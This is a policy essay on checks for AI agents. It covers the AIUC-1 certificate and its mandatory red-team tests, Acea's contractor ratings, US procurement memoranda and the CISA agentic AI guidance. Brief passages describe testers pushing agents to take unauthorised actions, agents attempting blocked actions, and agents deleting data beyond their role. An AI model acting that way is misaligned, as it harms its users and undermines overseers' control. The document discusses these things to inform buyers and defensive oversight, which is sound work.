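AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agents, in 2025. Most earlier certificates covered a supplier's general security or management. Cabahu's *axigetik*, which helps suppliers apply for the certificate, lists 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

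The controls most relevant to containment concern tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. An assessor would look for restrictions on which tools the agent can use, limits on the number or value of transactions, and a log of every call. Human approval is a supplementary control, which seems sensible because people often approve dangerous requests without noticing the danger.

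In a separate test, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its role. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* shows that this test is mandatory at least every three months. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit for AIUC-1, says that an auditor must also review the production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate.

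This is far more than most buyers could do, and more than TRUSTe seems to have done. If an agent withstood 3,000 different attacks without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate against attacks of that kind. But the result would be weak evidence about mistakes the agent makes when nobody is attacking, such as deleting the wrong folder. A buyer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate, and check how many attacks succeeded and what they achieved.

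The buyer also needs to know which product passed. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. A supplier could certify an email agent that only drafts replies, then sell a version that also sends and deletes emails. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates do not show that a customer has configured a particular agent properly. It also recommends a new assessment when the model, tools or permissions change. A company that runs 500 tasks a week would run 6,500 in the three months between tests, possibly on a model that nobody has tested for the certificate.

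Zeltser is most concerned about AIUC's incentives. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The supplier picks its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC staff helping the applicant find and close gaps. This help may well make agents safer, but it also gives AIUC a stake in the applicant's success.

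Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lax certificates would cost them money, because they would have to pay for incidents involving the agents they insure. This is a real difference from TRUSTe, which accepted no liability to users. However, this incentive protects buyers only to the extent that certified agents are also insured and AIUC bears a good part of the losses itself. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes the standard as voluntary and the insurance as something a supplier can add.

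Nobody seems to have compared incident rates for certified and uncertified agents, as Edelman did with websites. Until somebody does, the certificate is good evidence that a supplier has put an agent through serious tests, but weaker evidence that the agent is safer than its rivals.

### Supplier ratings

A rating based on past work gives a supplier something to lose after the sale. The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from electrical work in Rome. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies Acea, a utility that hires contractors to maintain its power grid. After several deadly accidents, Acea began inspecting contractors' work in October 2007 against 136 quality and safety criteria, such as the condition of machinery and the use of safety measures on site. It randomly chose which contracts to inspect and which engineers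 to send.

Acea had until then awarded contracts on price alone. In December 2007 it told contractors that the inspections would count towards future awards, with each bid scored as

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × rating

The discount is the percentage by which a bid undercuts Acea's maximum price, and the rating is the weighted share of criteria the contractor met over the previous twelve months. A contractor that met 90% of the criteria could therefore tie with one that met 60% while offering a discount ten percentage points smaller.

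| Period | Share of inspected criteria that contractors met |
|---|---|
| Before the announcement | About 25% |
| Before the first auction that used ratings, in May 2010 | Over 80% |
| Once ratings counted | About 90% |

Contractors improved most on the criteria with the most weight, so they were evidently responding to the rating. They do not seem to have neglected everything else, because blackouts, which the rating did not include, also became shorter and less frequent than at comparable utilities. Acea's water service, where it had not introduced ratings, did not improve.

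Acea paid about the same as before. In the original version of the study, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) found lower prices just after the announcement, when contractors were competing for work that would earn them a rating, and higher prices once they had a good rating. The 2023 version estimates that the average winning discount would have been 27.0% in auctions on price alone, compared with 26.8% under the rating system, a difference that could be due to chance. Winning contractors' profits fell by about 12%, which helps explain how Acea got better work without paying more.

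Even on a pessimistic estimate, the change cost Acea €2.2 million a year, while shorter blackouts alone were worth about €6.6 million a year to its customers. (The paper says that each customer avoided 43 hours of blackout a year, but its total is correct only for 43 minutes.)

Contractors strongly opposed the rating system, and lawyers disagreed about whether it complied with European rules, which generally require public buyers to judge the bid rather than the bidder. After 36 auctions, new managers at Acea returned to awarding contracts on price alone, but compliance still stayed at around 90%. Acea had kept the inspections and given its inspectors the power to stop work over major violations, so this power may have mattered as much as the rating.

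Andreyanov and colleagues say the system suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar contracts. Most companies buy an email agent once every few years, and one customer's opinion matters little to a large supplier. A national government or a group of companies that shared its records could keep useful ratings. US federal agencies already record how contractors perform and share the results under a 1994 law.

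Acea's measures would transfer to software better than its auctions would. Fatal accidents were too rare to be a useful way to compare contractors, so Acea counted small violations, which were common. A rating for suppliers of AI agents could count excessive default permissions, attempts at blocked actions, unannounced model changes and delays in fixing known flaws.

Rating software would still be harder than rating building work, because a fair rating would have to separate the supplier's defaults from the customer's changes, and it would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model.

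### Public buying rules

Governments can require contract terms that a private buyer has to negotiate. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, the White House's budget office (OMB) told federal agencies to prevent suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid contracts that make it difficult to change supplier. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before use, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI (broadly, AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety). An agent that handles an agency's routine mail might not count as high-impact, even with permission to delete everything.

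In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, which covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models. Both concern a model's answers and have little to do with containment. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026, but the clause would bind a supplier only once it is in that supplier's contract.

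In defence, according to Mahmood, the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act directs the Secretary of War to develop security standards for AI and impose security requirements on contractors. The act sets no specific timeline for the standards, which would apply only to companies that sell to the department. Mahmood wants them to cover training data, staff and data centres to prevent tampering during a model's development. That would address a real danger, but a model with permission to delete an inbox could still do so even if nobody had tampered with it.

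NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, covering their security and how they prove their identity to other systems. NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The guidance that covers containment in the most detail is also voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most office agents, since they read private mail or customer records.

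Other parts of the guidance are easier to follow. Organisations should give a new agent narrow access, widen that access in stages, and reduce it after failures. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and should be unable to change its own permissions or alter its logs. Somebody in the organisation should be legally accountable for it. The guidance also suggests asking whether the organisation could drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

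| Rule or advice | Who must follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | Use of government data, ease of changing supplier |
| OMB's M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Testing, monitoring and human oversight |
| 2026 defence act | The Department of War, and its AI contractors once it issues requirements | Cyber and physical security of AI |
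| NIST's standards for agents | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them | Security and identity of agents |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Permissions, autonomy and containment |

What an agent can access is therefore covered least in the binding rules and most in the advice. A buyer can close part of this gap by copying the advice into a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to deliver the agent with its narrowest permissions switched on and to give notice before changing the model. If broad access makes an agent look better, the permissions requirement would counter that advantage, because every supplier would have to compete with the same narrow access.

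### Do these remedies favour large suppliers?

Suppose a certificate costs a supplier $100,000 a year, however many customers it has. That is $100 per customer for a supplier with 1,000 customers, and $5,000 per customer for one with 20. A company with 500 tasks a week could easily cover the $5,000, because choosing B over A is worth $182,000 a year to it. The choice is worth only $18,200 a year to an office with 50 tasks a week, so the certificate would use up more than a quarter of the benefit.

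Warranties can also favour large suppliers, because a large supplier can pay claims from its own funds and a small one may have to buy insurance. But small suppliers have the most to gain from credible certificates, because buyers may trust a famous company without one, while an unknown supplier with an excellent sandbox has few other ways to show how good it is.

Supplier ratings pose a problem for newcomers, who have no past performance to rate. FREE Policy Briefs (2014) noted that little was known about whether such ratings keep new sellers out, even though public buyers in the EU spent about €2.4 trillion in 2011. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past performance and entry in procurement*, found that some rating systems deter new suppliers but well-designed ones need not.

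Acea gave any contractor with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average rating of the other bidders. This is fair to honest newcomers, but an AI agent supplier with a terrible record might exploit it by starting again under a new name. After Acea's announcement, 36 contractors that had bid before never bid again, and only three new ones appeared. Those that left were smaller on average, but this doesn't show that ratings drove small firms out, because they left gradually and the differences in size could be due to chance.

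Buyers can reduce the burden on small suppliers by asking them to demonstrate a result rather than hold a particular certificate. For example, a small company can prove that its email agent's credentials do not allow it to delete mail permanently by letting the buyer try, which takes an afternoon.
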